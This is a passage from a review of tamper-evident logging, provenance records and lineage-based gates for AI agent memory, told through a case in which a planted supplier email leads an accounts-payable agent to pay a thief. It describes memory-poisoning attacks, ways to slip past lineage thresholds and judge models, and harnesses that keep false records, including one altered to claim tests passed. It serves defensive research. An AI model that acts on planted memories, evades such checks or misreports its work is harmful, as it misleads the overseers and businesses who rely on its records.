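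One of these documents, *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026), does cover memory. It adds two optional fields to a rival action record. The first, a "memory chain root", is a hash that commits the operator to the contents of the agent's memory up to a given point. The second holds the operator's claim that the decision did not rely on quarantined entries, meaning entries from untrusted sources that nobody has cleared. Rampalli warns that neither field proves anything until a verifier checks it against the memory records.

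If the operator registers such a record with a custodian, the memory gets an outside checkpoint each time the agent acts. The company could not alter the March entry after the payment of 9 June without contradicting the hash in the payment record. In May, it could still have altered the entry if the agent had taken no recorded action since March, because no outsider would yet have held a hash that covered it. To close that gap, the operator has to send memory checkpoints to an outsider on a schedule, whether or not the agent acts.

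### Public blockchains

A custodian is not the only place to leave a checkpoint. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, put theirs on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and that no single party can easily rewrite. Their recorder stores each tool call as an event, with details such as the proposed action, any human approval and hashes of the sources the agent retrieved. It links the events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over each batch, usually of 100 events. It then combines the tree's top hash Mₜ with the result for the previous batch:

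Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Only Rₜ, which is 32 bytes long, and a pointer to the previous value go on the blockchain. The events stay with the operator.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by tampering with a log of 10,000 synthetic events in four ways, at ten positions. A "fork" is a second, internally valid history that branches off the first. The percentages show how often each version of the system detected the change.

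| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The fork results are the most informative. The hash chain caught nine out of ten edits only because the simulated forger, unlike the manager in the invoice case, did not recompute the later hashes. In the fork test, the false history was internally consistent, and nothing exposed it without an outside checkpoint. The test's design almost guaranteed the perfect score with the blockchain, since it compared forked batches with published hashes that they could not match. That score confirms that the software works as intended, but does not measure how well the system would withstand a determined operator.

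The delay is small. With every layer switched on, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch and the program had to prepare a blockchain transaction.

Bindschaedler and colleagues present the blockchain as the only option they compared in which the disputing parties need not agree beforehand on whom to trust. The parties must still agree on where to look, because each recorder publishes under its own identity, which readers learn from the operator, for example in a signed notice. An operator could run two recorders under two identities and send different notices to the auditor and the lawyer. This would create another split view, and again the readers must compare notices or a regulator must keep a single register of them.

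The operator can also change events before their batch closes. At one event per second, this window lasts 100 seconds, and the operator can lengthen it by publishing late. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that someone has to watch for such delays.

### Qualified timestamps

A timestamp authority offers a simpler service. It receives a hash and returns it signed, together with the time. The EU's eIDAS rules on electronic trust services define "qualified" timestamps, which come from approved providers. Data under a qualified timestamp are legally presumed intact, according to Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, so in a dispute whoever claims that the data have changed would have to prove it.

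Mandato is a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It compares each tool call with a signed mandate, a document stating what the agent may do and on whose behalf, then permits the call, blocks it or refers it to a person. It records every decision in a hash-chained log, groups the records into Merkle trees and has the top hashes timestamped at intervals. The system is still being built, and qualified timestamps are planned for later. Racioppi reports targets but no measurements. One target is to add no more than 5% to the typical duration of a tool call in 95% of cases. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare timestamps with their blockchain.

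Racioppi expects an auditor to be able to verify the log's completeness and integrity without trusting the operator, "in the spirit of Certificate Transparency". That expectation is reasonable for integrity over time, because a manager who rewrites the March entries in June cannot obtain a March timestamp for the new version. But a timestamp authority signs any hash it receives without checking whether it extends an earlier one. A company that kept two logs from the start could have both timestamped every day and decide later which to show the auditor.

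Timestamps are therefore enough against an operator who starts forging after a dispute begins, which is probably the more common case. If the operator plans ahead, someone has to check that each checkpoint extends the previous one. Racioppi mentions co-signing as a possible defence against an operator who suppresses records before a checkpoint. If the co-signers also verified consistency proofs, they would be acting as witnesses, and their signatures would also rule out a second log.

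## How lineage records show where a memory came from

Checkpoints and witnesses can show that nobody has altered the bank-details note since March, but not where the note came from. To make its origin traceable, the company's software has to record the note's link to the email when the agent writes the note.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general vocabulary for such links, called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) builds it from three types:

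- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as an email or one version of a note.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Saving a note is an activity.
- An agent bears some responsibility for what happened. PROV uses the word broadly, so the company and its employees count as agents, as does the accounts-payable program.

In a shortened form of PROV's notation, the history of the payment looks like this:

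```
used(save_note, email)
wasGeneratedBy(bank_note, save_note)
wasDerivedFrom(bank_note, email)

wasDerivedFrom(merged_note, bank_note)
wasDerivedFrom(merged_note, terms_note)

used(pay_invoice, merged_note)
wasAssociatedWith(pay_invoice, payables_agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(payables_agent, company)
```

An investigator can trace the payment back through the merged note and the bank note to the email. Each version of a note is a separate entity, so if an employee had typed in the account number in May, an accurate record would show a new version attributed to that employee.

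The third line is needed because the first two state only that the agent used the email and produced the note, not that the note derives from the email. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas. The painter used that paint and produced a painting, but the painting does not derive from it. Derivation also requires some influence, and PROV does not specify how to establish it, which is the difficult part when a model reads forty items and writes one sentence.

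### Standards for files, software and agents

Other provenance standards serve narrower purposes. C2PA, from a coalition of technology and media companies, attaches a signed statement to a photo, video or other media file that records how it was made and edited. In-toto produces a signed record of each step in making software, with hashes of the input and output files. SLSA sets security levels for software builds and has a format for recording which build system made a package and from what source code. Ouyang and Hou point out that in-toto and SLSA deal with static artifacts, not derivations that a model performs while an agent is running.

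An operator could record an agent's note as if it were a software build, with the contents of the prompt as inputs and the note as the output. But an auditor can often repeat a build's fixed steps and compare the results byte for byte. A model may word its note differently each time, ignore most of its inputs, or add a detail that appears in none of them. So even an accurate list of inputs would not establish where an account number in the note came from.

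*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents. It adds types for tool runs, model calls, prompts and responses, and connects these to the rest of a workflow in one graph. A programmer adds one line of code to each tool and wraps the model in a small program that records its inputs and outputs.

The example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. A language model chooses the control settings for each layer, partly based on its earlier choices, so one error can carry through the whole print. Researchers can use the graph to trace a bad layer back to the prompt and response behind it. The evaluation demonstrates such queries but does not measure how often they lead to the true cause.

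Souza and colleagues want to use the graph to find, among other things, which specific input led an agent to a decision. But the graph links each model call to its whole prompt, so if the prompt contains a dozen memories, the trail leads back to all twelve. The design also has no type for persistent memory, so the bank-details note would have to be recorded as a general data object.

### What a MemLineage entry contains

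MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou's defence against planted memories, is designed for stored notes and tries to record how much each source contributed. For the merged note of 14 April, an entry would contain the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number for the entry |
| Content | The text of the merged note |
| Writer | The agent, user, tool or outside party that wrote it |
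| Source hash | A hash of the original data that the entry descends from |
| Context hash | A hash of the prompt at the time of writing |
| Trust level | A number from 0 to 3 |
| Parents | The identifiers of the bank-details note and the payment-terms note |
| Weights | A number from 0 to 1 for each parent |
| Time and nonce | The time of writing, and a random value used only once |
| Signature | The writer's signature over all the other fields |

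Each entry has room for only one source hash, so the list of parents must record most of a merged entry's lineage. The context hash is useful only if the company has also kept the prompt.

Trust level 0 is for trusted material, such as a user's own instructions. Level 3 is for external material such as web pages and third-party documents, which would include the supplier's email. Level 1 is for entries that a model derived from trusted material, and level 2 is for entries it derived from untrusted material.

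Because the signature covers the parents and weights, an outsider cannot remove the email from the list without detection. The operator can, because it controls the keys and can sign a new version. *MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness as circular, because the disputed memory and the fields used to verify it are in the same store. The paper's fallback is a watermark, a hidden pattern in choices that the memory software makes anyway, such as which of several suitable entries to update. In the paper's tests, a verifier with the secret key recovered the full 40-bit mark from the final memory store alone. The mark can help show whose system wrote the store, but not which email a note came from.

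An outside checkpoint protects lineage better. MemLineage's Merkle log hashes each entry's identifier and signature, so a checkpoint of the log commits the operator to each entry's parents and weights as well as its text. As built, however, the system keeps the log's top hash on the machine that runs the agent.

### Three ways to set the weights

MemLineage links an older entry to a new one, as its parent, if the older entry was in the model's context (the text the model was processing) when the model wrote the new one. These links form a graph, and each link has a weight. An email can be a parent only if it has its own entry.

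The software can fill in the parents automatically by keeping the results of the latest retrieval and attaching them to the next write. This can miss parents that the definition includes. Suppose the agent looks up the bank details, then the payment terms, and then writes a note combining them. By Ouyang and Hou's description, the software would list only the payment terms as a parent unless the calling program declared the bank details too.

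The simplest way to set weights is to give every retrieved item and tool output a 1. This takes almost no work and never gives a listed parent too little weight, but it puts warnings on many entries. Suppose 5% of entries come from outside and the agent writes each summary from eight entries picked at random. About 34% of the summaries will have at least one outside parent. If the agent then writes each new summary from eight of those, about 96% of the new ones will have an outside ancestor. Real retrieval selects related entries, so the spread would be less even, but a warning on nearly every note is of little use.

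A second method uses another language model to score how much each parent influenced the new entry, which takes one extra model call per write. This judge has to read the suspect text, so a thief's email could include an instruction to give the email a low score. Ouyang and Hou reduce this risk by passing the text as quoted data and telling the judge to follow no instructions in it. They also consider at most 20 candidates and cut each one off at 2,000 characters, so the judge would not see bank details near the end of a long email.

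The third method reads the model's attention, internal numbers that indicate how strongly the model draws on each earlier piece of text as it writes. This requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models do not normally offer. Ouyang and Hou call this their strongest method but leave testing it to later work.

### How a warning passes from one entry to the next

A new entry takes the riskiest trust level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold, τ:

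trust(c) = max over parents p of ( 1[w(p, c) > τ] × trust(p) )

Here c is the new entry and w(p, c) is the weight of parent p. The term in square brackets is 1 if the weight exceeds τ and 0 otherwise.

Take the merged note, with τ at 0.30. Suppose the bank-details note has trust level 3 and weight 0.6, and the payment-terms note has level 0 and weight 0.9. The two products are 3 and 0, so the merged note gets level 3. Adding more trusted parents would not dilute the warning. (The formula copies the parent's number, so a summary of external material gets a 3 and not the 2 that the definitions suggest. MemLineage's check on sensitive actions treats both as untrusted.)

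Ouyang and Hou then asked what happens when an agent summarises a summary several times over. They replaced the judge with a script whose weights fall at each step k:

wₖ = 0.9 × 0.7^(k−1)

| Step | Weight | Warning at τ = 0.10 | Warning at τ = 0.30 | Warning at τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | kept | kept | kept |
| 2 | 0.630 | kept | kept | kept |
| 3 | 0.441 | kept | kept | lost |
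| 4 | 0.309 | kept | kept | lost |
| 5 | 0.216 | kept | lost | lost |

They ran chains of one, two, three and five steps, and the fourth row is calculated from the formula. At τ = 0.30, the warning remains after three steps but is gone by the fifth. The fifth summary then counts as trusted, and so does anything the agent later derives from it alone.

A higher threshold τ protects less because more links fall below it. To keep the warning through all five steps, τ must be below about 0.216. An operator who tested only one round of summarising would wrongly conclude that any value below 0.9 was safe.

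These weights are assumptions, so an operator can't use them to predict how quickly a real judge's scores would fall, or whether they would fall. A judge would score each summary against the entry directly before it, and the fifth summary may follow the fourth as closely as the first followed the email. With a constant weight of 0.9, the warning would survive any number of steps at τ = 0.30. The more general danger is a single low score anywhere in the chain.

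The theorem behind the design also depends on the weights: if a chain of entries begins with one at trust level 2 or 3, and every link has a weight above τ, then the last entry is also at level 2 or 3. The proof goes link by link. Each such link passes the parent's level to the child, and taking the maximum cannot reduce it.

The guarantee is sound, but it depends on the recorded weights, which may be wrong. If the judge gives a weight of 0.1 to an email that in fact supplied the account number, the condition fails and the theorem no longer applies. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that they have not proved how reliably any of their methods would keep the weights of a real chain above τ.

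### When no parent exceeds the threshold

If every parent's weight is at or below τ, MemLineage marks the new entry as trusted. It therefore fails open, meaning that it allows an action when it lacks evidence. Ouyang and Hou first call this choice conservative because the software does not record an untrusted ancestor without evidence. They later acknowledge that it is the most permissive choice for the check that allows or blocks a payment.

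An attacker can therefore succeed without forging anything, by manipulating the judge into scoring every parent low. An ordinary fault might have the same effect. When the judge's service times out, the software assigns a low weight, which Ouyang and Hou say "triggers safety". Under the default rule, it does the opposite unless that weight still exceeds τ.

Ouyang and Hou suggest that an operator could instead mark entries with no parent weight above τ = 0.30 as untrusted and accept more false alarms. That is the better default for an agent that can move money, but it doesn't help when a harmless parent exceeds the threshold. If the payment-terms note has a weight of 0.9 and the bank-details note has 0.2, the merged note takes its level from the harmless payment-terms note, and the changed default doesn't apply. Ouyang and Hou also suggest falling back on the first method, which counts everything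 retrieved. That would catch this case, but it would also bring back the spreading warnings.

### Being in the prompt and influencing the output

A list of parents can show that the email was in the model's context when the model wrote the note, but not that the email or any other listed item affected the note. If the list is complete, it also rules out documents that are not on it, since text that never reached the model could not have shaped the note.

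Wang and colleagues separate these claims by the evidence each one needs. Applied to the invoice case, four of their relations look like this:

| Relation | Claim | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The harness put the note in the prompt on 9 June | Read the log |
| Depend-on | Without the note, the agent would have paid a different account | Run the step again without the note, or track the flow of information |
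| Derive | The note's account number came from the email | Compare the texts, or rely on the agent's own account |
| Support | The email was a good reason to change the account | Judge the content |

More detailed logging helps only with the first row. Wang and colleagues therefore advise operators to log each step but not each word, and to spend the rest of the budget on making runs replayable and having people judge the evidence. They argue that without replay, an auditor can reconstruct what happened but cannot claim that the agent would have acted differently without a given memory.

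To replay the payment, an investigator would restore the prompt of 9 June, remove the bank-details note and run the step several times, because a model's output varies. If the agent now usually pays the old account or asks for instructions, the note influenced the original payment. The test needs the exact prompt, the same version of the model and the same settings. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review of AI in research computing, recommends recording all three, along with the decision rule and the resulting action, whenever a model's output steers a workflow. Even with these records, a company could not run the test if its supplier had withdrawn the model.

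Replay can also mislead. If the prompt contained both the March note and the merged note, each with the same account number, removing only one would probably change nothing. The investigator would have to remove both to see their effect.

Comparing texts is sometimes enough to show where a value came from. If a long account number appears in the email, the note and the payment order, and nowhere else in the prompt, it almost certainly came from the email. A web page that made the agent less cautious about new suppliers would leave no matching text. Lineage evidence is therefore strongest for copied values, which include the account numbers and addresses that matter in payment fraud.

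The meaning of a MemLineage weight depends on the method used to assign it. Under the first method, a weight of 1 means only that an item was present. Under the second, it means that a judge was certain of the item's influence. The entry doesn't record the method, so an auditor who sees only the number can't tell which meaning applies. Wang and colleagues propose labelling each link to show whether software recorded it during the run, a person or model inferred it afterwards, or the agent declared it. Such a label would make MemLineage easier to audit, and a signature on the entry would then cover both the score and its basis.

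### What else a memory record should hold

Even with a perfect list of sources, an agent could not tell whether it should still rely on a note. Wang and colleagues recommend recording several further items, but a MemLineage entry has no field for most of them.

| Item | For the bank-details note |
|---|---|
| Transformation | The agent summarised the email and did not copy it word for word |
| Confidence | How sure the software was that it had extracted the details correctly |
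| Validity | The period in which the details apply |
| Conflicts | An older note gives a different account |
| Invalidation | Staff marked the note unusable after the supplier complained |
| Later use | The agent relied on the note for the payment of 9 June |

A record of later use lets an investigator search forwards from the false email to every other note and payment that relied on it. MemLineage supports part of this search because later entries list their parents.

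Current memory systems rarely go this far. Wang and colleagues rated seven of them, including MemGPT and Mem0, and found that all at least partly supported recording writes and retrievals. None fully handled conflicts or checked memories against their evidence, and the best could only partly detect outdated entries. Some security tools outside the memory system handled conflicts better, but they track how a memory affects the current run without keeping its history.

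The record of conflicts might have been the most useful item for the invoice company, because it could have raised an alarm before the payment. Wang and colleagues distinguish a contradiction, in which two items cannot both be true, from an invalidation, in which a later item makes an earlier one unusable. A new item can invalidate an old one only if its source is at least as authoritative as the basis for the old one. An email from an unfamiliar address contradicts the bank details on file but lacks the authority to replace them. If the memory service resolves the conflict by keeping the newest version, the thief's account number replaces the real one, and a complete lineage record will show how that happened.

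## Whether lineage stops planted memories from causing harm

A complete lineage record would explain the false payment afterwards. Software could also read that record on 9 June, before the money leaves, and refuse a payment that relies on an email from an unfamiliar address. Ouyang and Hou built MemLineage for this purpose, and other researchers have since tested similar defences.

### How planted memories cause harm

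An outsider can poison an agent's memory just by putting text in front of the agent. Early demonstrations differed mainly in how the hostile content got in. AgentPoison (2024) planted entries that the agent retrieved only when a later request contained a chosen phrase. MINJA (2025) needed no direct access to the memory, because the attacker asked ordinary-looking questions that led the agent to store harmful entries. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports success rates of at least 80% for AgentPoison and 76.8% for MINJA. MemoryGraft (2025) planted false records of past successes, which the agent would imitate when given a similar task. In Zombie Agents (2026), the attack closest to the invoice case, an agent reads a hostile web page, saves some of it through its normal memory updates, and acts on it in a later session.

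Newer memory systems are still vulnerable. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source systems by adding one hostile instruction to something the agent read in its first session. The agent then went on with ordinary tasks, and it carried out the instruction in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. When the researchers tuned the wording to each system, the range rose to 30% to 71%.

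Four of the five systems stored some form of the instruction almost every time, so most of the difference between them came from retrieval. Graphiti, for example, stores long records but returns short facts extracted from them, and those facts often left the instruction out. In all five systems, the instruction also spread to new entries, which can happen when an agent acts on it and saves a note about the task.

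### Why a valid signature does not help

The accounts-payable agent wrote the bank-details note, so the note carries the agent's valid signature. Summarising can also make a claim look more authoritative than its source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page with an instruction to resume a certain workflow whenever someone sets up monitoring. The agent's summary records this as the user's own workflow, which leaves no suspicious wording for a filter to detect.

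Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 350 pairs of histories. In one history of each pair, the user states something, such as a preference. In the other, the same statement comes from a source without the authority to settle the matter, such as a third party's report. Seven AI models each turned the histories into memories under seven sets of instructions.

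In 48 of the 49 combinations, the models stored some unauthorised statements with more authority than their sources had. In the other combination, they stored no unauthorised statements. On average, the models left out 74% of these statements, stored 18% with too much authority, and stored 8% with the source's limits intact.

The researchers also gave models a stored statement without its source and a task that depended on it. The models took the action in 50.3% of cases where the source did not permit it and 49.4% of cases where it did. The stored text was the same in both, so the models could not tell the cases apart.

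In a test of the whole process, from history to action, labelling each memory with its authority reduced unauthorised actions from 59 of 350 to none. The agent completed 140 authorised tasks with the labels and 139 without them.

### A gate before sensitive actions

MemLineage does not rely on the model to respect a label. A separate program, the gate, reads the labels and decides whether a tool call may go ahead. The operator first lists the sensitive tools, such as those that send money or email, write files or run code. On 9 June, the process would go like this:

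1. The agent's search returns the merged note. The software verifies the note's signature and its place in the log, and drops the note if either check fails.
2. The software looks up the trust level that the note inherited from the email. It puts the note into the prompt between markers that state this level.
3. The model proposes a payment.
4. The gate compares the payment's details with the marked entries, to find out which of them supplied the account number and the amount.
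5. The gate applies a rule to each detail. For example, an account number may have to come from a trusted bill or a new request by the user.
6. The merged note is neither, so the gate blocks the payment.

The operator can choose a milder response than refusal. The gate can refer the decision to a member of staff, or remove the untrusted text and let the model try again. It can also replace the suspect account number with one from a trusted source, which Ouyang and Hou call authority repair.

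A model deceived by the email cannot get past the gate by misreporting which entries it used, because the gate does not rely on the model's report. Step 4 can still fail. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, points out that comparing text can miss a value that an attacker has disguised. A model might also assemble a value from several fragments, none of which matches the whole value.

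### What MemLineage's tests found

Ouyang and Hou first ran three scripted attacks, with no live model involved.

| Defence | Backdoor, as in AgentPoison | False experience, as in MemoryGraft | Hostile text that the agent summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | attack succeeds | attack succeeds | attack succeeds |
| Signatures and a Merkle log | attack fails | attack succeeds | attack succeeds |
| MemLineage | attack fails | attack fails | attack fails |

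Signatures stop the backdoor because its entries come from a writer with no registered key. In the other two attacks, the agent itself signs the hostile entry.

Each cell in the table is one fixed scenario that gives the same result on every run. The table therefore shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would work in practice. MemLineage also ran with its simplest weighting method, which counts every retrieved item in full, so the test provides little evidence about the language-model judge that can set the weights instead.

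In the next test, which used live models, an agent summarised an outside vendor's document in one session and retrieved only the summary in the following session. With no defence, gpt-5.3-codex, an older OpenAI model, carried out the harmful tool call in five of 20 trials (25%). With MemLineage, no harmful call went through in 20 trials. The 95% intervals overlap, at 11% to 47% without the defence and 0 to 16% with it. A smaller model, gpt-5.4-mini, made the call in two of ten undefended trials and none of ten defended ones. A third, gpt-5.2, never attempted the call, so its trials did not test the defence.

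Ouyang and Hou also connected the gate to AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks while reading data that contains an attacker's instructions. They tested six combinations of a banking task and an attack. With ordinary settings, one of the six succeeded against the undefended agent. They then made the agent easier to fool by having it treat records from its tools as trusted instructions.

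| Defence for the credulous agent | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Tool calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Signatures only | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| MemLineage, refusing the call | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 |
| MemLineage, removing untrusted text and retrying | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 31 |
| MemLineage, with authority repair | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4, and 4 repaired |

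Retrying was expensive because the model kept proposing the same bad payment.

These results are stronger evidence about the gate than about lineage. AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions, so the gate received its labels from the test software rather than from a history of derived notes. The correct payment details for authority repair came from the benchmark's own answers, which stood in for a trusted source such as a bank's invoice records. A company with a reliable register of suppliers' accounts could get much of the same protection by restricting its agent to paying the accounts listed there.

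### Three ways round the lineage check

All of these tests assume an honest operator. Even then, an attacker who knows the design can get around it. Ouyang and Hou tried three such attacks and found that the default settings allowed the harmful action in all three.

| Opening | Stricter setting that closes it | Harmless workflows blocked, of four |
|---|---|---|
| The new entry lists no parent | Refuse sensitive actions based on entries without parents | 1 |
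| The untrusted parent has a weight of 0.2, below the threshold of 0.3 | Count every listed untrusted parent with any weight above zero | 0 |
| The weights fall over five rounds of summarising until one is below the threshold | Use a lower threshold for repeated summaries | 0 |

The stricter setting blocks an ordinary workflow in which a user saves an instruction to send an email, and the agent later retrieves it and sends the email. The instruction has no parent because it came straight from the user. The user would have to confirm the request or link it to a trusted source.

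The zeros in the last column offer limited reassurance. Ouyang and Hou calculated these figures from the rules without running the workflows. Two of the four workflows contain only trusted material, and the other two use outside documents only to answer questions. None combines trusted and untrusted material in a sensitive action, as the payment of 9 June does. Most of the false alarms from counting every weak link would probably occur in such mixed cases.

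Stricter settings also can't restore a link that the software failed to record. If it lists the payment-terms note as a parent but misses the bank-details note, the new entry still has a parent, so the rule against entries without parents does not apply.

### Cruder and rival defences

An operator could avoid the problem of weights by withholding stored memory from the agent. Ouyang and Hou built a simple version of this defence, modelled on a system called Memory Sandbox. Their version stopped all three scripted attacks but failed all four harmless workflows, since each needed the memory.

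A less drastic approach treats everything the agent does after reading untrusted material as tainted. Ouyang and Hou compared this taint rule with finer rules that apply to individual details of an action. They used 13 legitimate actions, covering bank transfers, emails, file access and data sent to other services, each with both trusted and untrusted material in view. None of the actions was completed under the taint rule, while 9 were completed under the finer rules, which still blocked every value that came from the attacker. This is the best argument for detailed lineage, although the scenarios were scripted and the taint rule was again the researchers' own version of a published idea.

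Screening the content of new memories looks weaker. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a filter that caught 83% of ordinary hidden instructions refused none of 360 poisoned memories. A memory that gives a false account number for a supplier, for example, needs no suspicious wording. Another defence, A-MemGuard, compares the reasoning that related memories lead to and looks for outliers. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that this cannot work for memories that are plain facts, because plain facts have no chains of reasoning to compare. *MemPoison* (2026) tested several families of defence and found that none covered every stage of an attack.

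NeuroTaint, the closest rival to MemLineage, traces the influence of untrusted material by meaning, even when an agent has reworded it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which introduced NeuroTaint, reports that the system found 28 of 30 harmful flows that crossed sessions or agents. Fides, which discards its trust labels at the end of each run, found 5. When a language model then judged whether the flows NeuroTaint had found were unsafe, the combination caught between 63% and 90% of 200 unsafe scenarios, depending on the model, with at most one false alarm. The spread suggests that a defence that relies on a judge may be limited by which model an operator is willing to pay for.

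Ouyang and Hou object that NeuroTaint does not sign its labels, so an intruder who can write to the memory could relabel a hostile entry as trusted. MemLineage's signatures would expose that change, unless the operator made it.

### Tests by other researchers

Neither of the two closest independent tests used MemLineage's own code. Louck wrote a version of MemLineage's rule and tested it on eight models alongside other defences. This version stopped every direct attack, while 84% of direct attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. When the attacker disguised the source, 47% of attacks succeeded despite the rule, compared with 68% without a defence.

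The lineage rule failed when the agent rewrote the hostile text as its own note and when a trusted tool repeated the text. A tool might do this if someone at the invoice company had copied the thief's account number into the supplier directory. In a smaller test on three models, a stricter version that refused whenever the source was unclear stopped the attacks that used rewritten notes. But 74% of the attacks through trusted tools still succeeded, and the stricter version blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear.

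The failure on rewritten notes occurs largely because Louck's test assumes that rewriting cuts the link between the note and its source. MemLineage tries to keep that link by automatically listing whatever the agent last retrieved. The trusted-tool problem is harder to dismiss because the record correctly shows where the agent got the number, but the tool itself has bad data.

Louck's alternative labels each item by the channel it arrived through, and anything the agent or a tool derives from an untrusted item is also labeled untrusted. A payment based on untrusted material needs confirmation from two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of that exact payment. No attack succeeded against this design in the main tests. But it too depends on knowing what the agent had read when it wrote a note, and its rule for passing on labels is close to MemLineage's simplest weighting method.

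Motwani (2026) asked in *Ask, Forget, Repair* whether operators need a gate if the model can see the labels. Six current models worked through 60 simulated sessions of office tasks, with 150 planted items for each model. The table shows the percentage of planted items that later caused a wrong action.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown to the model | Labels enforced by a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
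| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Labels alone were nearly enough to prevent harm in four models, but clearly not in the other two. An operator may not know in advance which kind of model it has, and an update can change whether labels are enough, so there is a good case for a gate. Llama's remaining 5% came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. The figure rose to 15% when that user approved half of them.

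When nobody was attacking, the gate also lowered the share of requests that the agents completed correctly without involving the user, from between 89% and 100% to 86%. An agent generally had to ask the user one question about each legitimate fact from outside, such as a supplier's real change of bank account, and could then rely on the answer. For payments that seems reasonable, since a careful clerk would also make a phone call before using new bank details.

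When the software was allowed to merge a user's statement with an untrusted note, the result took the untrusted label, and cautious models asked again for facts the user had already supplied. For Gemini, 80 of 155 exchanges were such repeats. Zhan and colleagues went further and labelled every memory by the least trusted source in the whole history. Unauthorised actions fell to 5%, but so did authorised ones. The invoice company's memory service should therefore not have merged the payment terms with the bank details in April.

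Lineage also helped remove planted items from memory. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that contained a planted item. No planted items remained in memory with lineage labels, but between 67% and 93% of those stored remained without labels, because the agents' notes did not record their sources. Motwani didn't measure how many legitimate memories disappeared along with the planted ones.

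The attacks in this study were simple, fixed texts. Many other defences that did well against fixed attacks have failed against attackers who adapted to them, so the zeros in the table are likely to understate the risk wherever protection depends on a person's or a model's judgement.

### Whom the gate protects

These defences protect an operator from outsiders, and tamper-evidence adds little to that protection. Louck tested this by removing the hash-chained log from the design that had stopped every attack. The design still stopped every attack, and the agents completed 96% of their tasks with or without the log. Louck therefore describes the log as a tool for auditing, not enforcement.

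The log could still help an auditor judge how well the gate works. It records each decision to allow or refuse an action, so an auditor could look for a source that suddenly produces many trusted entries, or for payments that staff approved after the gate had flagged them. For this review, the log needs the same outside checkpoints as any other record.

The operator's staff also choose which tools are sensitive, which sources count as trusted and how high to set the gate's threshold, and they can switch the gate off. Xu and colleagues state that forged or mistaken labels would defeat their own gate, which relies on labels that the platform keeps. At the invoice company, a working gate could have stopped the payment on 9 June. But the supplier's lawyer could not have used it to find out whether a manager had edited the note in May, because the manager's colleagues maintain its labels.

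## What a verified record can still leave out

Hash chains, checkpoints and lineage labels depend on what the company's software recorded. They protect false entries just as they protect true ones, and they can't supply entries the software never made.

The harness usually writes the only record of an agent's run, so a later investigator has only the harness's version. Dai and colleagues studied this problem in *Hearsay*, which they named after the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct do not prove that conduct.

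### False records that pass the check

Thirteen of the sixteen agent frameworks in the study keep no record that an outsider could check. The other three keep an append-only log, but each framework's own software writes its log. One of the three adds a checksum, which the same software computes.

The sixteen include OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI but not Claude Code, whose source code is not public. A language model read each framework's code, gave these verdicts, and quoted the lines it relied on. A model from another company gave the same verdict on fifteen and gave the sixteenth partial credit where the first model gave none. People re-judged some of the study's other findings, but not this one.

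To see whether a hash chain would help, the researchers added one to aider, an open-source coding agent, and then altered aider to keep false records. In 14 runs, aider left out one of the model's replies. In another 14, it added a claim the model never made, that the model had rerun all the tests and they had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the records were already false when the software computed the hashes.

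Records can also lose content unintentionally. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects them and prompts the model for a single call, but its saved record omits both the reply and the rejection. The same happens when a call includes a setting that SWE-agent doesn't accept. In 28 runs of the unmodified program with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 19 records lacked tool calls the model had made. In total, 37 of 412 calls were missing.

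The refused calls never ran, but they show what the model tried to do. If the accounts-payable agent had tried to pay three different accounts at once on 9 June, an investigator would want to know.

How often the records were misleading depended on the model. The study's automatic checks, which miss some cases, found misleading SWE-agent records in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. An operator that switches models can therefore make its records less complete without changing the recording software. Across all five harnesses tested, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader.

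### What readers notice

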